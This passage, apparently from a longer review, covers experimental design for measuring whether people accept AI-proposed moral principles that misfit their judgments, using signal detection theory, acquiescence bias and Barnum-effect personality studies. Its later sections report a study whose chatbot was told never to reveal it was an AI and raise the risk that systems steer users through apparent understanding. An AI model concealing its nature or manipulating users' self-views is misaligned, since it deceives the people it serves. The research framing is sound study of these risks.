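One source of the lean is what survey researchers call acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* by randomly giving people one of two opposite statements, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or the same sentence with "did not endorse". If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who accepted the first statement would equal the share who rejected the second. The shares differed for most of the 53 questions they asked people in the United States and China. Acquiescence raised estimates of conspiratorial belief by up to 50%.

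Hill and Roberts repeat three explanations from earlier research for why people tend to agree: it may be part of their personality, they may be responding to the higher status of whoever is asking, or they may not know what else to answer. The last two seem likely to matter in a misfit test. Many people have never put their moral principles into words, so they may not know what to answer, and they may defer to a system that appears to have just analysed them.

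If all the misfits in the table are exact reversals, they allow the same measurement here. Without attribution, 74% accept the original principle and 62% reject its reversal. On Hill and Roberts's assumption that habit raises both acceptance rates equally, the best estimate of genuine agreement is the average of 74% and 62%, which is 68%, and the lean towards yes is 6 points. With attribution, the shares are 82% and 40%, so the estimates are 61% for genuine agreement and 21 points for the lean.

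The strength of this tendency to agree depends on who takes part. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated the experiment in August 2025 on the platform that Hill and Roberts had used and on a panel with better-quality respondents. The gap between the two wordings was about 12 points on the original platform and about 5 on the better panel. Attention checks did not fully remove the problem. A misfit test on a poor panel could therefore find high acceptance of misfits for reasons that have little to do with moral principles.

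Attribution may also change how a principle seems to people, and c cannot distinguish this from a change in their readiness to say yes. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this problem in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. They simulated observers who judged lines of 5 and 7 centimetres, and built in the illusion by making each line look 13% longer or shorter. The simulated observers never changed their criterion for calling a line long, but the illusion still appeared entirely in c and left d′ unchanged, because it shifted both lines in the same direction.

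*The ownership memory self-reference effect shifts recognition criterion but not recognition sensitivity* found this pattern for possessions. Assigning objects to people as their own changed the criterion they later used to recognise those objects, but not how well they told old objects from new ones. If the label "your principle" has a similar effect, c will change and d′ will not. By Witt and colleagues' argument, that result could mean either that Nora says yes more easily to a principle that strikes her exactly as it did before, or that the label has made the principle feel like hers. Researchers would need other evidence to decide, such as whether she later uses the principle to judge new cases.

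### Yes or no, a rating, or a line-up

A yes-or-no question is closest to the format that principle-proposal systems usually use. It also yields d′ and c, and researchers can ask it with and without attribution. But a reluctant yes and an enthusiastic one count the same.

A rating scale records the difference, but the usual analysis compares average ratings, which also depend on how people use the scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled people rating true and fake news on a seven-point scale. In every version, the two kinds of news were equally easy to tell apart, and only the use of the scale changed. The average ratings differed by 0.997 points when people used the whole scale, 1.184 when they were stricter about giving high ratings, and 2.180 when they gave mostly ones and sevens. Someone comparing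 the first and last versions would wrongly conclude that people had become more than twice as good at telling true news from fake.

Higham and colleagues recommend a measure that depends on which ratings are higher, not by how much. Researchers treat each point on the scale in turn as the lowest rating that counts as a yes, and calculate the two acceptance rates each time. They plot each pair of rates on a graph and measure the area under the curve that joins the points. For a misfit test, the area is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen fitting principle gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen misfit. It is 0.5 when people cannot tell them apart and 1 when they always can. In the three versions of the news model, the area varied by only 0.019.

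This can reverse a study's conclusion. Bad News, an online game, teaches players the tricks of fake news. Researchers had found that people rated all news as less reliable after playing, with the largest drop for fake news, which looked like better judgment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment, the area was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference well within chance, but players had become clearly more sceptical of all news. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that an earlier reanalysis of all the available data had found the same in all but two cases. Explaining to users how principle-proposal systems make mistakes could likewise lead them to reject more principles, whether or not those principles fit their case judgments.

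In a line-up, people see their own principle next to one or more misfits and try to pick their own, as students did with personality profiles in the astrology study. They don't need a criterion, because they only have to choose the principle that feels most like their own. For a line-up with two options, Stanislaw and Todorov's formula gives an expected success rate of 75% for the d′ of 0.95 from the invented example and 68% for a d′ of 0.66, compared with 50% for guessing.

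A line-up can't measure suggestibility. The researchers tell Nora that one of the two principles is hers, and she has to choose one whether or not she believes them. Their claim gives her no reason to favor either principle. She might pick correctly every time and still accept any principle that doesn't fit her case judgments if a system shows it to her by itself, labeled "your principle".

Blind rating, in which people judge principles without any claim about their source, also hides suggestibility, because there is no attribution to respond to. It corresponds to the second row of the invented results, where d′ is 0.95. Researchers who used only blind rating would not learn that d′ drops to 0.66 when the system displays a claim about the principle's source.

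People can also choose correctly in a line-up by ruling out the misfit. *Is Novelty Detection Important in Long-Term Odor Memory?* raises this problem for tests in which people smell two odours and pick the one they have met before. They can pick the right odour without remembering it if they notice that the other is new. To address this, the paper added a third answer, "neither", for people to whom both odours seemed new. The same option would help in a misfit test, where Nora may recognise neither principle, but it would bring back the criterion that the line-up was meant to remove.

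People's scores can also depend on whether they choose between items or say yes or no to one at a time. In *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases*, younger and older adults took a memory test in both formats, and both groups had a higher d′ when they chose between items. People may therefore do well when choosing among several principles and less well with the single principle and "I agree" button that a real system gives them. For a study of suggestibility, the best choice is probably a yes-or-no question or a rating, with and without attribution, followed by a choice among several principles.

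### How many people a study needs

The number of participants needed depends on which comparison matters. The sample sizes below are based on the invented rates and assume that each person judges one principle. With these samples, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none.

| Question | Comparison | People per group |
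|---|---|---|
| With attribution, do people accept fitting principles more often than misfits? | 82% and 60% | 66 |
| Does attribution raise acceptance of misfits? | 60% and 38% | 80 |
| Does attribution add more points for misfits than for fitting principles? | 22 and 8 points | 326 |
| Does attribution raise acceptance of fitting principles? | 82% and 74% | 420 |
| Does attribution lower d′? | 0.95 and 0.66 | 690 |

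Each of the four groups needs 326 people, so the study needs about 1,300 in all. The number per group is so much larger than 66 because the difference between 22 and 8 is only 14 points, and it carries the chance error of four percentages instead of two. The calculation multiplies each of the four rates by its complement (0.82 × 0.18, for example) and adds the products to get 0.8156. It then multiplies this sum by 7.84, the constant for 80% power and a 5% significance level, and divides by 0.14 squared.

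A study with 66 people per group would detect the 14-point difference only about one time in four, so a null result would be very weak evidence that attribution affects both kinds of principle equally. Even the main result, the 22-point gap between fitting principles and misfits, would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

### Showing each person several principles

Researchers can get more data from each participant by showing, say, ten principles that fit the participant's case judgments and ten that don't. Because each participant judges both kinds, someone who agrees with everything adds equally to both endorsement rates and cannot create a false gap between them.

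Asking each person about several misfits also shows whether acceptance is concentrated in some people or spread across everyone. If each person sees only one misfit and 60% accept it, then 60% of people might accept any misfit, or everyone might accept about 60% of misfits. A developer would want to know which, because the first result calls for protecting a particular group of users and the second for changing what everyone sees.

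Pooling one answer from each person can also understate discrimination. Half of the people might be like Wixted's participant B, who says yes to 98% of old items and 50% of new ones. The other half might tell old from new equally well but be more cautious, and say yes to 50% and 2%. Everyone would then have a d′ of 2, but the pooled rates would be 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3.

A handful of principles per person is too few for individual scores. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* gave each participant two false news items, so a person's score on those could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% are also a problem because z is infinite for both. A common correction adds half a yes to the count and one to the total, so someone who accepts five fitting principles out of five gets a rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%.

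Ten answers from one person also carry less information about the overall rate than one answer each from ten people. If a person's answers about misfits have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, ten of them are about as informative as 3.6 independent answers. A participant who has read "This comes from your own answers" above several principles she dislikes will also stop believing it. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each person fewer misfits, and they can check for it by comparing responses to the first principle with responses to later ones. They should also show each person the claim on every principle or on none, since anyone who saw it on only some might guess what the study is about.

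Principles vary as well as people. A study with thousands of participants but only four principles might find a large effect of attribution that depends on the wording of one of them. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models in place of separate scores for each person. For a misfit test, such a model could be:

z(chance of a yes) = lean + *d′* × fit + person + principle

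Here fit is ½ for a fitting principle and −½ for a misfit, and the lean is c with its sign changed. The last two terms account for some people agreeing more than others and some principles being more popular. Researchers can then let the lean and d′ differ between people who saw the attribution and people who did not. If we ignore differences between people and between principles, attribution raises the lean from 0.17 to 0.58 and lowers d′ from 0.95 to 0.66 with the invented rates.

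### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers should publicly register the choices that could change the result before they collect data. These include how low a fit score must be for a principle to count as a misfit, whether "partly" counts as a yes, which inattentive participants they will exclude, when they will stop recruiting, and whether the main test concerns percentage points or d′. In the invented example, a shift in c alone would raise endorsement by 16 points for misfits and 12 for fitting principles. A researcher who chose the measure after collecting the data could therefore report either that attribution raises endorsement more for misfits or that it does not change discrimination.

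Researchers can still change a registered analysis, but registration makes the change visible. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* had registered an analysis of d′ that counted ratings of six to ten as a yes. The data did not follow a normal curve, so the researchers switched to a test that doesn't require one and reported the switch.

### Patterns of results

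The next table lists some patterns that a test of fit and attribution could produce, with all rates invented. The first figure in each pair is the acceptance rate without attribution, and the second is the rate with it.

| Fitting principles | Misfits | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 85% → 87% | 20% → 23% | Agreement is good evidence of fit, and attribution hardly matters. |
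| 90% → 92% | 85% → 88% | Agreement is almost no evidence of fit. The principles are widely appealing, or people agree out of habit. |
| 74% → 86% | 38% → 54% | Attribution increases the lean towards yes but leaves discrimination unchanged. |
| 74% → 82% | 38% → 60% | Attribution increases the lean and also makes people worse at telling fitting principles from misfits. |
| 74% → 84% | 38% → 38% | Attribution helps people recognise principles that fit, without making them accept more misfits. |
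| 74% → 60% | 38% → 25% | Attribution makes people more suspicious of every principle. |

In the second row, suggestibility is very low, because attribution raises endorsement of misfits by only three points. A study that reported only this effect would not show how readily people endorse misfits even without attribution.

The third and fourth rows look alike, and researchers would need the 690 people per group to tell them apart reliably. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to drop the words "your principle". If attribution only makes people more inclined to say yes, dropping those words would lower approval without making it more informative. If attribution also makes them worse at telling principles that fit their judgments from those that don't, dropping the words would make each yes better evidence of fit.

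The fifth row would be good news for developers, since it would mean that attribution prompts people to compare the principle with what they think. A similar improvement appears in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), where a training session on telling AI-generated images from real ones raised analysts' d′ by 0.36, with no reliable change in c.

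If people accept most misfits when they see them one at a time, a line-up at the end can help to explain why. In the line-up, they try to pick their own principle from a pair. If they pick correctly 90% of the time, they can recognise their views but are not using that ability when they click "yes", so showing users two rival principles might be enough to fix the problem. If they choose at chance level, they cannot tell which principle matches their judgments even when they try, so a better screen is unlikely to help.

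## Do people accept false accounts of their own personality?

The closest precedents for a misfit test are experiments on personality. Psychologists have people fill out a questionnaire, give each person a description supposedly based on their answers, and ask how accurate it is. The description may be genuine, random, the opposite of the genuine one, or the same for everyone.

### One sketch for 39 students

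The best-known experiment is a classroom demonstration described in Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). The 39 students in his introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire on such things as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical, and most of their thirteen statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two seats apart so that they couldn't read each other's sketches.

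The students rated the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), and the average was about 4.3. They also marked each of the thirteen statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted about ten.

| Statement in the sketch | Students who marked it true, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| You have a tendency to be critical of yourself. | 38 |
| Disciplined and self-controlled outside, you tend to be worrisome and insecure inside. | 35 |
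| Security is one of your major goals in life. | 28 |
| Your sexual adjustment has presented problems for you. | 18 |
| Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic. | 12 |

So the students did not agree with everything. They were least critical of the questionnaire, which all but one of them rated at 4 or 5. The student who gave the sketch its lowest rating, a 2, accepted only five statements but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Ratings of the sketch rose with the number of statements a student accepted, but ratings of the questionnaire did not. Developers who ask Nora whether their system works well may therefore learn little about whether she agrees with its principles.

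People's memory of having agreed may not be reliable either. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, he asked the students to recall their ratings. Half of the sixteen who had given the sketch a 5 remembered giving it a lower rating.

### What the demonstration leaves out

Psychologists later named the effect after P. T. Barnum, a circus owner who aimed to have a little something for everybody. The students were not necessarily wrong to agree, since most people do criticise themselves. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the early research, Dickson and Kelly (1985) object to calling such people gullible. People accept many of these statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with.

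Forer's sketch is comparable to a generic moral principle, not to one that does not fit a person's own case judgments. No student received a clearly false profile. No student received a genuine one either, so the demonstration cannot show whether the class would have rated a genuine profile higher.

Forer concluded more narrowly that a client's agreement cannot validate a personality test. His demonstration supports this, because his students endorsed a questionnaire that had contributed nothing to their sketches. He wrote that validating a test would require clients to confirm a variety of predictions that differ from one client to the next.

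A much larger study has the same gap. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), Gonthier and Thomassin gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology students in five successive cohorts. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the researchers introduced it as "a validated, state-of-the-art personality test". The test had thirty ordinary items, such as "I tend to procrastinate", and twenty "life dreams", such as winning the lottery or living forever.

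Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. The average rating was 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, lower than the 4.3 that Forer's students gave his questionnaire. With so many participants, the 85% has a margin of error of only about 1.5 points. But the study doesn't show whether students can tell a true description from a false one, because Gonthier and Thomassin did not compare the fake test with a real one.

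### Real profiles against their opposites

In *Your NEO summary*, Poškus, Kairys and colleagues (2014) did make a comparison. They gave 269 Lithuanian university students a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness). The test's publishers supply a one-page summary sheet with three statements for each trait, for high, average and low scorers, and the examiner ticks the one that applies. The statement for high neuroticism, for example, is roughly "sensitive, emotional and prone to negative feelings".

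About 175 students came back a week later for their results. The researchers had randomly assigned them to receive either a real summary (55 students) or an inverted one (120 students). To invert a summary, they ticked the "low" statement for every trait on which the student had scored above 50, the population average, and the "high" statement for all the others.

On a scale from 1 (entirely inaccurate) to 6 (entirely accurate), the students rated the real summaries 5.04 on average and the inverted ones 4.31. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, but they still rated the opposite of their own results well above the midpoint of 3.5.

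The area measure that Higham and colleagues recommend can also be calculated from the published statistics, and is about 0.69. This means that a student given a real summary would give a higher rating than a student given an inverted one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

Some of the inverted summaries were only mildly wrong. Someone who scored 51 for extraversion is about average, so calling her an introvert is less inaccurate than it would be for a high scorer. If scores follow the usual bell curve, around four in ten people fall into the average band on any given trait, but Poškus and colleagues treated all of them as either high or low scorers. Some of the apparent error may therefore have come from people whose inverted summaries were not far off.

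A follow-up added two more kinds of feedback. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, randomly gave 243 students one of four profiles, each with the student's name on it:

- the real profile
- an inverted profile
- a flattering profile, with low neuroticism and high scores on everything else
- a universal profile, with average scores on everything

The students gave their real profile, the flattering profile and the universal profile a median rating of 6 out of 7 each, and gave the inverted profile, which described the opposite of their personality, a 5. Their ratings separated real from inverted profiles a little better than in the first study, with an area measure of about 0.75. But because they rated the flattering and universal profiles as highly as their own, the test's publishers could have got the same ratings without scoring anyone's answers.

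Asking people how specific a profile is to them can reveal that it would fit almost anyone. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which Harris and Greene (1984) gave students genuine, inverted or Barnum-style feedback and asked them to rate its accuracy and its individuality separately. The students rated the Barnum feedback as more accurate than the other two kinds, but less individual. In a misfit test, researchers could likewise ask Nora both "Do you hold this principle?" and "Would most people agree with this?" If the principle is generic, she should answer yes to both. People seem to need the second question, because in other experiments in the review, participants who were not asked directly about uniqueness rated a general sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general.

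### Degrees of falsehood

Andersen and Nordvik (2002) used arbitrary profiles, which were close to the truth on some traits and far from it on others, whereas an inverted profile is wrong on every trait. According to Nordvik and Stokkan (2005), in *Måling av personlighet* ("Measuring personality"), the closer a score was to the one people got when they later took the test, the more they agreed with it. Researchers could use the same design for moral principles and plot endorsement against the whole range of fit scores, without having to decide where misfit begins.

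Nordvik and Stokkan infer that the Barnum effect hardly applies to Big Five traits. The trend alone does not show this, because agreement could rise with accuracy and still be high for badly wrong scores. The averages of 5.04 and 4.31 in the Lithuanian study are an example.

Another doubt is that people saw the arbitrary profile before they took the test, so it may have influenced their answers. Dickson and Kelly report a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. On a later questionnaire, those with the "high" profile rated themselves higher on these traits than those with the "low" one. If something similar happened in Andersen and Nordvik's study, some people came to resemble a score after reading it, rather than agreeing with it because it already resembled them. Collecting the case judgments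 before anyone sees a principle avoids this problem.

### Picking one's own profile

People do somewhat better when they can compare profiles directly. In *Science versus the stars*, by Wyman and Vyse, students picked the right personality profile about 80% of the time. That is higher than the 69% from the Lithuanian ratings, even though a stranger's profile should be harder to rule out than an inverted one. One likely reason is that each student compared the profiles personally, while the Lithuanian ratings came from different people, some more generous than others, which makes the difference between real and false profiles harder to detect.

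Discover Magazine reports that when the students chose the best of all four descriptions, two from the personality test and two from astrology, 55% chose their own personality profile, 10% chose someone else's, and 35% chose an astrological chart. Wyman and Vyse also found a Barnum effect in the accuracy ratings for both kinds of description, so being able to pick out their own profile did not stop students from rating descriptions generously.

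People can fail to recognise a description of their own personality even when it comes from a respected test. In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, Carlson (1983) asked volunteers to pick the reading that astrologers had written for them from a set of three. They did poorly, but they also failed to recognise their own results on the California Personality Inventory, a standard test. Carlson therefore drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of the experiment, since the readings might have been false or the volunteers might have been poor judges of any description of themselves.

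Likewise, if people cannot pick out the moral principles that a system inferred for them, the system may have inferred them poorly or the task may be too hard. Researchers can find out which by adding an easier test, such as asking people to pick out a principle they wrote down a week earlier.

Carlson also controlled for some readings being more appealing than others. Each volunteer had a matched partner with the same sun sign who saw the same three readings, none of which was the partner's own. If partners chose the volunteer's reading as often as the volunteers did, its appeal could not come from its accuracy. Researchers could use matched partners in the same way for moral line-ups that include a reversed principle that fits nobody.

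Dickson and Kelly's review also includes mixed results from Greene, Harris and Macon (1979), who asked students to pick out their real profile on the California test from an inverted one. Senior and graduate students could do it, but a group of 17 second-year students could not. In a second experiment, other second-year students could, and they were even better at recognising their real scores on a test of abilities. The difference between the first two groups may therefore be due more to the small sample than to education.

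The astrologer Robert Currey, in a hostile critique of *Science versus the stars*, argues that people easily recognise a personality profile when it merely repeats their answers. Someone who ticked "confident at parties" will expect to read that she is outgoing. Currey has an obvious interest in the outcome, but his point is fair. He also notes that the astrological charts contained 29 statements, while the personality profiles covered only five dimensions, so the two tasks were not equally hard.

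A moral principle goes further beyond a person's answers than a Big Five summary does. Nora would recognise "You don't mind a white lie about a scarf" because she said almost exactly that. She has never said that sparing people pain excuses lies and broken promises in general, so she has to check whether that principle follows from what she did say.

### What makes a false description convincing

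People accept a false description of themselves more readily when it is vague. In their review, Dickson and Kelly quote a classification that includes double-headed statements, such as one that calls the reader generally cheerful but sometimes depressed, and statements that are typical of the reader's group, such as telling students that studying is not always easy. They also note that people can often easily tell true feedback from false when it is specific. A principle that gives definite verdicts on lies and promises should therefore be easier to reject than an appeal to thoughtfulness.

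People also accepted favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones in most of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review. The one exception relied on judges' impressions of the participants' comments, and later experiments that asked participants for ratings found the usual preference. Poškus and colleagues saw signs of the same preference in a separate group of 101 students. Those with average scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness tended to say that the statement for high scorers described them best.

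People also rate a description as more accurate if they believe it is specifically about them. Snyder and Larson (1972) gave people a general personality sketch and said either that it had been written for them or that it was generally true of people. Those who thought it was personal rated it higher. Several later experiments found the same, and two others found no significant difference. This is evidence that attribution raises ratings of descriptions that are true of nearly everyone. It does not show how much attribution would raise ratings of a false description, or whether the increase would be larger than for a true one. Answering that would require varying fit and attribution independently, as in the four-group design.

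The apparent source of the description has mattered less. Dickson and Kelly found no reliable difference in acceptance between computer and human scoring, or between high-status and low-status interpreters, except that people accepted unfavourable feedback more readily from someone of high status. But those computers only added up scores, and people may think differently about a system that seems to understand what they wrote.

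In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 participants fill in sham astrological and personality assessments and play a simulated investment game. The participants then read fictitious predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones.

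In the researchers' statistical model, the reference group (women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions) rated the validity of the AI prediction at 5.10 out of 7. The astrological prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the psychological one scored about the same as the AI one. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever their source, which was a larger difference than any between sources.

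People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the other two kinds. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that trust in AI resembles superstition. It could equally reflect response bias, since people who rate everything highly would produce the same correlation. The researchers found no evidence that an analytical thinking style made people more sceptical. As in Forer's classroom, nobody received a prediction based on what they had done, and every prediction came with a claim about its source. The results therefore show how sources compare, but not how well people detect a false prediction or how much more they believe one labelled "AI" than one with no label.

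### From traits to principles

Accepting an inverted personality profile is stronger evidence of error than accepting a moral principle that does not fit one's case judgments. Nora does not become an extravert by agreeing that she is one. But a moral principle is a claim about how people should act, and reflective equilibrium allows her to adopt it and revise the judgments that conflict with it.

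Principles may also be harder to tell apart than personality profiles, because so many of them are flattering. An inverted personality profile often contains something unwelcome, as when a calm person reads that she is prone to negative feelings, so she has a reason to object even if she has little insight into her own character. The stern and lenient rules about lying both describe a decent person, so neither gives her that reason. Principles may be more like the flattering profile, which Poškus's students rated as highly as their own.

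However, Nora can check a principle without knowing anything about other people, by applying it to the cases of the scarf, the injured cyclist and the hidden diagnosis. To judge a trait, such as whether she is unusually anxious, she needs some idea of how anxious other people are. Forer thought that people accept universal descriptions because they lack this frame of reference. Users may not check a principle against cases, though, when they are asked on screen for a quick yes.

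There is also some evidence that people know the more moral parts of their character less well. Before taking a long version of the Big Five test, 40 psychology students in Nordvik and Stokkan's own study drew the profile they expected to get. Their estimates for neuroticism correlated at 0.76 with their results. Of the thirty narrower traits, only four showed no statistically significant correlation: altruism (−0.15), openness to other values (0.02), sympathy for others (0.29) and modesty (0.31). The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and psychology students may be too similar on these traits for the test to tell them apart. But if the pattern holds more widely, experiments on extraversion or anxiety will make people seem better at recognising their own moral outlook than they are.

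## Can people tell an AI's account of their values from a random or opposite one?

The personality profiles in these experiments came from fixed lists of statements. A language model can write about a person from her own conversations and imitate how she talks, which might make a true account easier to recognise and a false one easier to believe. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a misfit test of such accounts, but it covers broad values, such as security or tradition, rather than principles for judging particular cases.

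### Four answers to the same question

Twenty participants chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It had instructions to behave like a close friend and never identify itself as an AI. The instructions didn't mention values, and participants talked about whatever was on their minds, from video games to burnout. Each participant sent 159 messages on average. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, and wrote three questions they would ask to decide whether to befriend someone.

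Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two were the same for everyone. One asked what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and the other asked whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom. The remaining three were the participant's own. Gemini answered each question four times:

- from a profile of the participant that drew on the chats
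- from the participant's questionnaire scores for the 19 values
- from random scores for the same values
- as someone with the opposite outlook to the one in the chats

Participants saw the four answers in random order, without labels, and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| Source of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own three questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
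| Chats | 4.80 (76%) | 4.95 (79%) | 4.83 (77%) | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 (77%) | 4.50 (70%) | 4.62 (72%) | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 (51%) | 3.35 (47%) | 3.70 (54%) | 51% |
| Opposite values | 2.85 (37%) | 3.10 (42%) | 2.27 (25%) | 35% |

The percentages are average ratings rescaled so that 1 is 0% and 6 is 100%, so 77% does not mean that 77% of people accepted an answer. The overall figures weight each column equally. Weighting the five questions equally instead would lower the figure for the opposite answers to 31% and barely change the others.

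The ratings can be roughly converted into endorsement rates by counting a rating of 4 or more as a yes and assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. By this estimate, participants accepted between 85% and 93% of the answers from their chats, depending on the question, and about half of the random ones. They accepted about 31% of the opposite answers on wealth, 40% on community and 18% on their own questions.

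Even with 20 people, the gap between chat-based and opposite answers is too large to be due to chance. On the community question, the gap was 1.85 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8. The small differences between chat-based and questionnaire-based answers could easily be due to chance.

### Recognising one's values or one's style

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a chat-based answer would get a higher rating than an opposite one 84% to 92% of the time. The equivalent figure for the Lithuanian students and their inverted personality summaries was 69%. But Yun and colleagues' participants could use clues unrelated to their values.

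Style was one clue participants could use to tell the answers apart. The rating covered both what an answer said and how it said it, because people in pilot tests had judged the two together. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the chat-based answer on community is casual and uses the word "gotta", while the opposite answer begins "Regarding the importance of societal structures, I would posit". A participant could reject the opposite answer for its style before learning which side it took.

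Personal facts were another clue, especially for the participants' own questions, where the gap was largest. Many of these, such as "What do you like to do for fun?", can be answered from someone's chats without understanding their values. An answer could also get the top rating despite being wrong. One participant asked about her Myers-Briggs personality type, and the chat-based answer guessed INFJ, an introverted type. She considers herself an ENFJ, the extroverted counterpart, but gave the answer 6 out of 6 because she thought the guess was fair given that Day knew her only from a chatroom.

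The answers also differed in appeal. In the printed example on wealth, the chat-based answer is that the rich should help solve society's big problems, while the opposite answer is that society can figure itself out. Many people would prefer the first answer whatever their values.

Gemini wrote both the questionnaire-based answers and the random ones from 19 numbers, with no information about how participants talk or live, so participants could not tell them apart by style or personal facts. The questionnaire-based answers still scored higher, by 1.30 points on wealth, 1.15 on community and 0.92 on the participants' own questions. These differences correspond to an area measure of between 0.69 and 0.76, about the same as in the personality experiments. This comparison is the study's best evidence that people recognised their values and not only their way of talking.

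The appeal of the answers could still explain part of this difference. Most people probably care more about their friends than about power, so random scores are likely to describe someone almost nobody resembles. The printed random answers repeatedly mention having a good time. A harder test would show each participant an answer based on another participant's questionnaire.

None of the answers was labeled with a source, so the study covers only the condition without attribution in the four-group design. It measures whether participants could tell the answers apart, not how suggestible they were, so nobody knows whether they would have rated the opposite answers higher under a heading such as "Written from your chats". The participants were also unusual in that they were all in their twenties and were recruited through the researchers' own networks.

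### When a random or opposite answer sounds right

Participants rated random answers close to the midpoint of 3.5, and a 3 on this scale already means "a little like me". Some gave middling ratings because the answers were pleasant or general enough to suit any set of values. The printed random answer on community, for example, calls for enough order to feel safe and enough freedom to do one's own thing. One participant attributed a decent-sounding line to chance. Random scores don't guarantee a clear misfit, because a model can turn them into something close to a generic principle.

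The average rating suggests that many of the random answers passed as genuine when people rated them. Yun and colleagues write that these answers rarely fooled anyone who read them closely, which may be true of the discussion afterwards.

One participant rated both the chat-based answer and the opposite answer to a question 6 out of 6. He said they did not contradict each other because each reflected a side of his outlook. Another participant gave high ratings to both answers to his own question about what evil is and whether we should get rid of it, one of the most explicitly moral questions in the study. He had wanted to hear what people associate with evil, not to sort them into opposing groups.

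Both men may have been right. An answer of several sentences can express an opposite outlook and still include much that a person agrees with, and a person can value both community and freedom. It is harder to agree consistently with both a principle and its reverse. If Nora accepted both "It is all right to lie to spare someone pain" and "It is wrong to lie to spare someone pain", she could not apply both to the scarf.

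### The participant who gave way

The same doctoral student also accepted an unplanned mismatch. In the last part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the values questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the chats. It matched the participant's own rating exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, so more than a third of its ratings were off by at least two points. Random picks on the six-point scale would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point at most 50% of the time.

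Participants could read the AI's reasoning for each rating, which it wrote in the first person as if it were them. The student had given 5 out of 6 to a statement about the importance of his country being secure and stable. The AI gave it a 2, reasoning that he didn't really think about this, but the subject had never come up. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

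Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment, and it adds to their worry about "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses apparent understanding to steer people. The AI had little evidence, since the student had sent only 70 messages, fewer than anyone else, and people can value a stable country without mentioning it to a chatbot. But he also said that people sometimes answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves, so his original 5 may have been too high. The study has no third measure to show which number is more accurate.

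Other participants faced disagreements of the same size or larger.

| What the statement calls important | Own rating | AI's rating | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | Accepted the AI's rating |
| Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | Thought the AI had drawn a fair distinction |
| Caring for nature | 6 | 2 | Objected that the AI had missed the link with his meditation |
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | Found it "super forced" to infer this from a cheap kebab |
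| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | Objected that she doesn't care what others think |
| Having the power to make people do what one wants | 2 | 5 | Rejected the rating as too strong |

Yun and colleagues chose which cases to describe, so two acceptances out of six is not an endorsement rate. The kebab case suggests why some explanations fail. That participant could point to a piece of evidence and say it proved nothing, while the student had no evidence to dispute because the AI had inferred his view from silence.

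Participants also compared charts of their values without knowing where each chart came from. They chose between their questionnaire chart and its mirror image, in which a value two points above their average moved to two points below it. They then chose between the AI's chart and its mirror image, and finally between the questionnaire chart and the AI's. Yun and colleagues report only the last result, in which 15 of the 20 participants preferred their questionnaire chart and five preferred the AI's. The first two results would have been especially useful because those comparisons test whether people can recognize a reversed profile, and a chart has no tone of voice that could reveal which one is reversed.

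### Moving towards the AI's profile

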